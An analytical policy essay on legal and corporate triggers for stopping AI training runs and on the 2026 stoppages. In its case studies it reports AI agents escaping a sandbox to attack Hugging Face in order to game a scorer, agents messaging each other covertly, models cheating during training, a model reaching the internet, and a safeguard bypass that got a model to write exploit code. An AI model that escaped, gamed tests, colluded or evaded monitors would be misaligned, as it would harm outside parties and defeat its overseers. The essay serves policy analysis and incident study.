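Between the two limits, however, the number only triggers a review, and the criteria for that review are much vaguer. The inspectors must check the run against the list of approved methods, but the draft does not say what else would justify a refusal and does not require them to give reasons. A Chinese inspector could block an American company's run to help a Chinese competitor, or the reverse. The United States could complain, and China would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within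 five days. The dispute would then go to the treaty's executive council, which initially consists of only the United States and China and acts only when both agree.

The head of the technical body can also change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. This power helps the treaty keep up with more efficient training methods, but a run that was legal when it began might have to stop before it finishes.

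A further rule requires any linked group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Countries would have 120 days to move their chips into such facilities, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, assuming a faster number format than the earlier estimates in this account did. An owner could therefore break the chip rule long before the training rule, or without training anything. Few private individuals own that many chips, but the drafters admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

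The EU's AI Act uses the size of a training run to trigger a much milder response. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Including advance knowledge matters because a very large site can cross the threshold in about three days. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they normally know how large a run will be before it starts.

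The developer can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A false alarm therefore means some expense and paperwork for the developer. But the Act generally exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so a company could train a model for purely internal research without any obligations to the Commission. The Act also does not cover systems built solely for military use.

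### Force under Article XII

Article XII of the draft treaty lets a member state act against another state or a private developer, including one outside the treaty. The member needs "credible evidence" that its target is doing forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to do it. Permitted actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes.

These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and force must be a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. When it acts, or as soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

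The operation must end if the coalition of member states certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, if the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or if the attacking state decides the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, the council also reports to a conference of all members.

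Article II requires members to assume that unauthorised AI development is "aimed" at superintelligence whenever it breaks the training limits, whatever the developer's intent. It provides no way to rebut this assumption. A weather institute that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a forecasting model without permission would therefore count as trying to build superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

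The drafters have good reason not to rely on confessions, since any secret project would deny its purpose. Assuming guilt would be a sensible basis for halting a run while inspectors investigate, but it is a poor basis for killing people, because the institute's offence might be failing to get a permit. The assumption does not apply to someone who merely keeps 17 undeclared chips, so an attacker would need separate evidence of what that person was trying to build.

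Article XII works best against preparations for a dangerous training run. The treaty forbids undeclared clusters, untracked chips and certain kinds of research, all of which leave traces that other countries might find. A state could act on those traces before training began, while it could still prevent the model from being created.

Its treatment of urgency is weaker. "Imminently" describes how soon someone intends to begin forbidden work, not how soon anybody will be hurt. A country that plans to start a year-long run tomorrow meets this condition, even if sanctions would have time to work. "Necessary" and "last resort" could correct this if members read them strictly. But a member can skip the peaceful steps in "time-sensitive situations", and it decides for itself which situations qualify.

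The draft does not define "credible evidence" either. Most people would probably take it to mean evidence that a reasonable person could believe, which is a much lower standard than the near certainty Dipert demands for preventive war. American officials found Curveball's claims about laboratories credible, though he had invented them. In the earlier numerical example, the discovery of a hidden cluster and attack code put the probability that a project was dangerous at 34%. Many governments would call that evidence credible, but the strike in the example required a probability of 40%. The attacking state also does not have to include its evidence in its public statement, so other countries might be unable to check it.

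Under the procedure, a surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the agreement of every council member, and the inspectors must be acceptable to the country they visit, but a military strike needs nobody's agreement. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre, and the United States could respond by bombing it. If the council's usual rule applied to the review afterwards, the United States could then veto a finding that the strike was unjustified.

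Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to state the limits openly. They also think a clear threat will deter more people from breaking the rules. These are fair arguments for Article XII, but they don't justify making force procedurally easier than inspection.

The clause's legal basis is weakest against countries that never join. A non-member has made no promise to limit its training runs, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Members can agree not to punish an attack on a non-member, but that does not make the attack lawful.

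### Waiting for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- An AI system, or someone else, interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
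- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from monitoring.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Only the second kind of incident requires anyone to suffer harm. The others are warnings that the system could do harm later. The bill also applies whether or not the developer meant any harm, so it suits cases where a well-meaning company has lost control of its product.

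Some of these definitions are very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill requires the Secretary's order to be proportionate to the incident, so a full shutdown would be hard to defend in that case. But the bill sets no standard of proof for deciding whether an incident took place.

Whether the bill covers unreleased models depends on how one reads the phrase "such technology". A company qualifies only if it operates an AI system that needed more than $100 million of computing to develop, makes "such technology" available to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the phrase refers to one particular system, an unreleased model is not covered. This is the simpler reading, and press coverage has followed it. If the phrase refers to large AI systems in general,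 a company that sells one such system is covered, and the misbehaviour of its unreleased models might count as well.

A new company with no customers would not be covered under either reading, even if it were conducting the largest training run in the world. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could use these updates to narrow the gap.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so companies can provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown. But this exception might also cover the breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill partly as a response to that breach. The government could argue that the test no longer took place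 in a controlled environment once the agents escaped, while the company could argue that it was still running a structured test. Congress could settle the point by ending the exception once a system affects anyone outside the test.

Ordinary training is not testing, so an agent that broke out during reinforcement learning would probably not fall under the exception. The bill mentions an order to stop inference but not an order to stop training. Stopping inference would also stop the rollouts that reinforcement learning needs. It would have no obvious effect on pre-training, although the Secretary might rely on the more general power to "shut down" a system.

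The $100 million limit behaves differently from a limit in FLOP. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours. At the speed used in the earlier examples, that amounts to

(5 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

As chips become cheaper, larger runs can stay under a limit set in dollars. If the price of computing halves, for example, the same money buys twice as much. The annual update could also correct this.

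A company would have to obey an order while challenging it. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The government can't issue an order until it learns of an incident, but the bill gives companies up to 15 days to report one, and fast-moving agents could finish an attack long before then.

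In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government is very unlikely to use the kill switch quickly enough. He fears that companies would do only what the law required, which would give the public a "false baseline of safety". He also worries that officials could abuse a switch that turns off a means of communication, and that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones that the law does not cover.

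His point about speed is persuasive against the government's order, but less so against the bill's other main requirement, that companies keep a working way to shut down their own systems, because a company's engineers could use it within minutes. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, points out that no law currently guarantees that they could. Thierer's concern about a false baseline would be more serious if the bill replaced a stricter rule. In response to the worry about China, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that customers will prefer systems that their makers can control. That may be true of banks and hospitals, but nobody has tested the prediction.

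### Forecasts of catastrophe

California's recommendations would let officials act on a forecast, because a law triggered only by an incident will miss a dangerous system that gives no warning. The state's Government Operations Agency worked with the state's emergency services office and outside experts to produce the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California announced the plan on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

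According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and cancel the order once the danger passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but would have to obey it until the court did so. The emergency services office would then investigate what happened.

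These powers would apply to unfinished models. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that companies would need tested plans for stopping training, disabling agents and cutting off access, in cooperation with their cloud providers. The company would be responsible for containing the problem first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not.

This sequence also produces evidence about intent, because a company that refuses to act on a warning comes close to proving that it will continue despite a known grave risk.

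California would require compelling evidence for an order that a court can reverse, whereas the draft treaty would require only credible evidence for a missile strike. A strike should require the stronger evidence, because a mistaken one does much more damage. California could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a short pause and reserve its high standard for longer shutdowns, since a training run might look dangerous for weeks before anyone had compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

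Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that nobody knows what evidence would trigger the new emergency powers or whether the shutdown procedures would work. California's plan partly answers the second concern, because independent bodies would test the procedures regularly. The first is harder to answer, because lawmakers could not list every trigger in advance. They could give examples, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server or a company failing a test of its ability to stop the model, but officials would still need some discretion.

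The recommendations treat automated AI research separately. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Officials could then track increases in that figure instead of having to identify the moment when people stopped being in charge. But they could not tell from the figure when the work became dangerous, because a company might use a lot of computing to automate harmless bug fixes and very little to find an important new training method.

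The plan would also give officials earlier warning. California's existing law on the largest models, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state would shorten the 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to report more kinds of incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the law covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which leaves out many intrusions by AI agents.

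None of this is binding until the legislature acts, and members could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Even a strong state law would have limits. Al Bayan reports that the plan acknowledges that models already running on independent servers elsewhere would be difficult to disable.

The EU can act on a forecast, starting with an evaluation of the model. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test a model itself if the company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by raising an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.

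Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model, where "necessary and appropriate", a looser standard even though these measures are harsher. The company can avoid an order by making binding commitments, or challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. If it disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

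These powers mainly control access to the European market, so the Commission could not use them to switch off a data centre in Texas. But a company training a model there might change it during the run if it expected to lose its European customers.

In Britain, proposals for a power to shut down data centres would add to a general emergency power that ministers already have. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make regulations when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or "is about to occur". The emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human life or the electricity supply, and the regulations must be urgently needed. They can authorise seizing property. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones.

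The 2004 Act is not limited to finished AI systems, so ministers could probably use it against a training run. They would have to argue that a disaster was about to occur, which would be difficult while the model was incomplete and nobody knew what it could do. Parliament could create a specific power over data centres that sets a lower standard for a short shutdown and keeps the strict standard for seizing equipment.

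The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about powers that have no stated trigger. It criticises the American government for using export controls against an AI company with little or no justification. The government did not have to meet a threshold or publish its reasons, so the company had little to challenge in court. A White House official has since said that the government would probably use such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato fears that a president could punish a company for its chatbot's political opinions by calling the chatbot dangerous.

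That is an argument for clearer laws as much as for weaker ones. Lieu's office also complains that officials had to use an export law "awkwardly" for a purpose it was not designed to serve. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least name the official responsible, require a report to Congress and allow an appeal. It would better satisfy Cato's objection if it also set a standard of proof and required the Secretary to publish reasons, without details that would help an attacker.

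### Making the developer prove safety

Except for the size limits, each trigger so far requires the government to find evidence of danger, so a lack of evidence favours the developer. A *safety case* requirement reverses this by making the developer present a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. The run cannot start without one, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

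Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must identify what could go wrong on an installation and explain how they will control it. They may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted their safety case.

*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out several arguments a developer could make that an AI model is safe: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it if it tried, or it would behave well even without those controls. The first argument is easiest to make for weak models and becomes unavailable as models improve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies safety cases to training runs, which is difficult because the model does not yet exist.

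A developer could deal with this by making its case in stages. Before the run, it would have to show that its computers are isolated, that staff can stop the run and that the weights are hard to steal. It could not yet show the model's capabilities, so it would forecast them from smaller models and promise to stop for tests at set points. If a checkpoint turned out to be more capable than forecast, the original case would no longer hold, and the developer would have to pause the run until it had made a new one.

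How well this works depends on the reviewers. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous, and that reviewers approve 90% of the harmless runs and 10% of the dangerous ones. The results would be:

| | Harmless runs | Dangerous runs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 891 | 1 |
| Refused | 99 | 9 |

The review reduces the proportion of dangerous runs from 1% to about 0.1%, but it raises 11 false alarms for every dangerous run it stops. To meet Compton's limit of three in a million, the reviewers could approve only about one in 3,700 dangerous runs. No existing test of AI systems is known to be that reliable.

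In this example, about 8% of the refused runs are dangerous. That is above the 2% threshold calculated earlier for a pause, so it justifies withholding permission, but it is far below the 40% threshold for a strike. A missing safety case shows that a developer has not done enough to establish safety. It is weak evidence that the run is dangerous and almost no evidence that anyone intends harm.

Critics also worry that companies would write impressive documents instead of making their systems safer, as has happened in Britain. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed the hazard and had become a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had a long record of service.

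Outside reviewers would reduce this risk if they did not depend on the company for work. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep AI laboratories happy so that the laboratories will hire them again. California's recommendations suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licence of any auditor who lacked independence or skill.

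California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols before starting to train their largest models. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, it would also have required a way to shut the models down. The Attorney General of California's *REGULATES CERTAIN LARGE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI) COMPANIES* (2026) summarises a ballot initiative that would create a commission to receive companies' safety plans and require notice before companies expanded a system's capabilities. Notice would give the commission time to ask questions, but it is a weaker requirement than a safety case because the company would not need to persuade anyone that the system was safe.

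### Resilience as an alternative

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published on AI as Normal Technology, the site of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should put most of their effort into resilience. This means making society better able to withstand misuse, for example by repairing software flaws faster, so that a dangerous model can do less damage.

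The essay calls an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure with more of these features should have a stronger justification. By this standard, the AI Kill Switch Act is fairly ordinary, because Congress would have to pass it and its orders would follow an incident. Requiring safety cases is more precautionary, but a legislature could still debate and amend the rules. The draft treaty's bans are extraordinary even if every government ratifies them, because they would stop harmless projects for years or decades.

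The essay's main practical argument is that restrictions delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. The methods for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would therefore have to restrict open weights, then online access, and perhaps research and researchers' movement. According to the essay, supporters of strong intervention should say where they would stop.

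Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months, but they draw the opposite conclusion and call for a pause everywhere. They also think advanced chips are scarce enough to serve as AI's equivalent of uranium. They specify in unusual detail where they would stop, and they include most of the restrictions the essay warns about. They would ban some research outright and monitor some researchers' jobs.

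They respond to the case for resilience by arguing that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have powerful AI before anyone has protected hospitals and power stations. A short pause and investment in resilience would then complement each other, because a few months' delay is far more useful to a government that uses the time to fix weak points.

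The advantage of resilience over every trigger in these texts is that nobody has to decide first whether a particular training run is dangerous. A hospital that repairs its network is safer whichever company's model attacks it. But resilience offers much less protection against a system that could defeat human defences in general, the danger the draft treaty is meant to prevent. People who think such a system is far off have good reason to put resilience first and keep emergency powers narrow, while those who expect one within a few years will want authority to stop the run that might create it.

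## What set off the stoppages of 2026

Most of these triggers are still proposals, but the stoppages of 2026 show what has led people to act. The American government forced two released models offline in June, and OpenAI later chose more than once to pause some of its own training.

| Stoppage | What set it off | Who held the evidence | Who acted | Stated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon researchers, then the government | US Commerce Department | None published |
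| OpenAI's research model, July | An attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | The incident itself |
| Astra, August | Tests of its hacking ability | OpenAI | OpenAI | A "Critical" rating that OpenAI could not rule out |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI | OpenAI | The incident itself |

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers then found a way around these safeguards and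 got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

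Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published in reply the same day, complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company obeyed, but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

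The government has said much less publicly. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It also cites an anonymous White House official's claim in Politico that the government spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls. If that is accurate, both the bypass and Anthropic's response to a warning triggered the order. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

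The company then tested other models on the same tasks and reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the Amazon report was very weak evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, because a harmless model would have produced the same results. The report's likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation of odds would be close to 1. Anthropic had a lot to gain from this finding, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

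The best argument for the order is that only the safeguards kept the abilities of Mythos 5 from the public. A small gap in them might have been the first sign of a larger one, and officials could not know on the first day whether it was. That would justify a short restriction while experts investigated. But this restriction was very disruptive, because hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

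Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the government then let the company restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which it did on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order.

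Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" when the controls ended. The Atlantic Council says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company cannot tell what would bring a similar order. OpenAI already faced this problem in practice, because the government had also asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

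Without a public criterion, outsiders also cannot easily rule out that the order was a pretext. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the dispute was still in court when the order arrived. The two actions may have been unrelated.

The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the severity that counts as an emergency, the notice a company will get and how it can appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

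These rules would be sensible for a product already on sale, although they would prevent officials from acting on a grave weakness before anyone had exploited it. They would not work for a training run, which may do no harm until the model already exists. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them, so it recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer. That is feasible for a released model, which other people can test, but there may be little other evidence about an unreleased one.

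Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would measure how far the bypass takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. A scale like this could give the government the public threshold it lacked in June, provided someone other than the developer did the scoring.

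### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face servers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

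Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack on Hugging Face for METR, with help from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

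OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. According to OpenAI's incident report, an agent in a training run tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, after the company had accidentally given it an impossible task. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this forbidden access around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the hacking tests. Staff traced the activity to the agents but advised there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, they discovered agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

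Stopping a test for a few days does a company very little harm, so the threshold for doing so should be low, probably lower than the 2% calculated earlier for a pause order. The evidence may already have met that threshold on 27 June. How unreasonable the decision was depends partly on how many similar alarms had been false, because staff who stop work at every alarm will get little done. But it is hard to defend restarting the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of the company's own network.

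OpenAI's warnings also failed to reach the people who could have connected them. The company acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. An outside body relying on those leaders for information would have known no more than they did.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It had told the police about the attack by the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received another internal alarm, and on 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an attacker had taken them, so the companies realised they were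 probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its models' role on 21 July.

It took OpenAI several more days to shut down the model fully. The company reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it ended all training and inference for the research model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. A government that ordered a company to stop a model would have to rely on the company to find every copy.

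Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record. A rule that required evidence of hostile intent would therefore have missed this case. The training records revealed more about the model's behaviour than about its developer's purpose. When OpenAI reviewed them afterwards, it found that cheating had increased during training and that the scoring had sometimes rewarded it. An inspector might have seen this before July, although OpenAI found it with better tools and hindsight.

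Most of what outsiders know about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at the company, and OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the incidents during training and the company's own response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and the agents were often unreliable. They also admit that they made some editing decisions partly out of worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's account of its missed warnings is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete.

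### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's next decision followed from a test result rather than an attack. The company's Preparedness Framework contains its own rules on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

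OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before acting, it would have spent another 25 days developing Astra under weaker protections. "Cannot rule out" is a very low standard of evidence, but it is reasonable for a delay that the company can reverse. It also fits the logic of a safety case, in which uncertainty favours waiting.

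On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results as reasons, and acknowledged that its monitoring had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. The expanded monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the inference it covers. That is a substantial amount, but much less than would be lost by leaving all the chips idle.

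These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models more widely. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause began on 20 September.

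OpenAI used the pause to test whether teams of AI agents could break out of its research environments. They could, and they found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, which matters because the agents in July had been very persistent.

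A pause also needs a threshold for ending it, and in this case OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough to resume. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

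The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic had announced in August that it had paused for several weeks some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By then, Anthropic and Meta had both admitted that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted.

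### How long outsiders waited

Delays matter because nobody outside the company can respond to an event until it is disclosed. Hugging Face told the public about the attack within days of detecting it, but other disclosures took much longer.

| What happened | Date | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training reached the internet | By 26 May | OpenAI published the dates on 26 August | 92 days |
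| An AI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Australia learned on 10 September | 84 days |
| Staff decided not to stop the hacking test | 27 June | OpenAI published the decision on 26 August | 60 days |
| The attack on Hugging Face began | 11 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 5 days |
| The same attack | 11 July | OpenAI admitted its models' role on 21 July | 10 days |
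| OpenAI resumed training | 1 October | OpenAI announced it on 23 October | 22 days |

At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips could complete almost three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP during an 84-day delay. An agency that learned of an incident this late could still punish the developer or change the rules, but it could not stop the run that was under way when the incident happened.

A shorter reporting deadline would help only if companies recognised what they had to report. Under the 48-hour rule that California's officials have recommended, OpenAI would have had to report a qualifying incident discovered on 27 June by 29 June, 12 days before the attack began. But its staff had reviewed the alarm and decided that the test could continue, so they might not have considered it an incident. The rule would need to name specific events, such as an agent reaching a network that its developer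 had closed to it, so that staff would have to report them even if they thought the problem was under control.

### Who can see an unreleased model

In these cases, developers held most of the evidence about their unreleased models and decided to stop them. No outside body halted a training run. The only government order concerned models that Anthropic had already released, and Amazon's researchers could test one of them because it had been released. Hugging Face came closest to being an independent source of evidence about an unreleased model, but only because the model had attacked it.

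The stated triggers were an incident, a test result or a way around a safeguard. None depended on the size of a run or the developer's intent. Even Lutnick's letter concerned what a foreign military might do with the models, not what Anthropic wanted. These cases don't show that intent never matters, because voluntary pauses come almost entirely from companies without hostile aims. A company that wanted to cause harm would be unlikely to pause its own training and publish the reason.

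The known cases are also a small and biased sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Neither figure includes incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed. A company that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds may therefore look more dangerous than one that does neither, and secret government projects do not appear.

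For the same reason, nobody can use these cases to calculate how often a given warning leads to real harm. That would require records of false alarms and of warnings that companies ignored with harmful results. Nobody can tell what would have happened if OpenAI had kept training in August or September, either. The pauses may have prevented another attack or interrupted runs that would have caused no harm.

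METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Law enforcement can go further and compel a company to hand over documents. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, other states asked it to preserve its records, and the Cato Institute cites reports of a federal investigation. A subpoena could reveal what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June, which the company had excluded from METR's investigation. But Alabama's subpoena arrived about six weeks after the attack, and OpenAI had already stopped training the model a month earlier.
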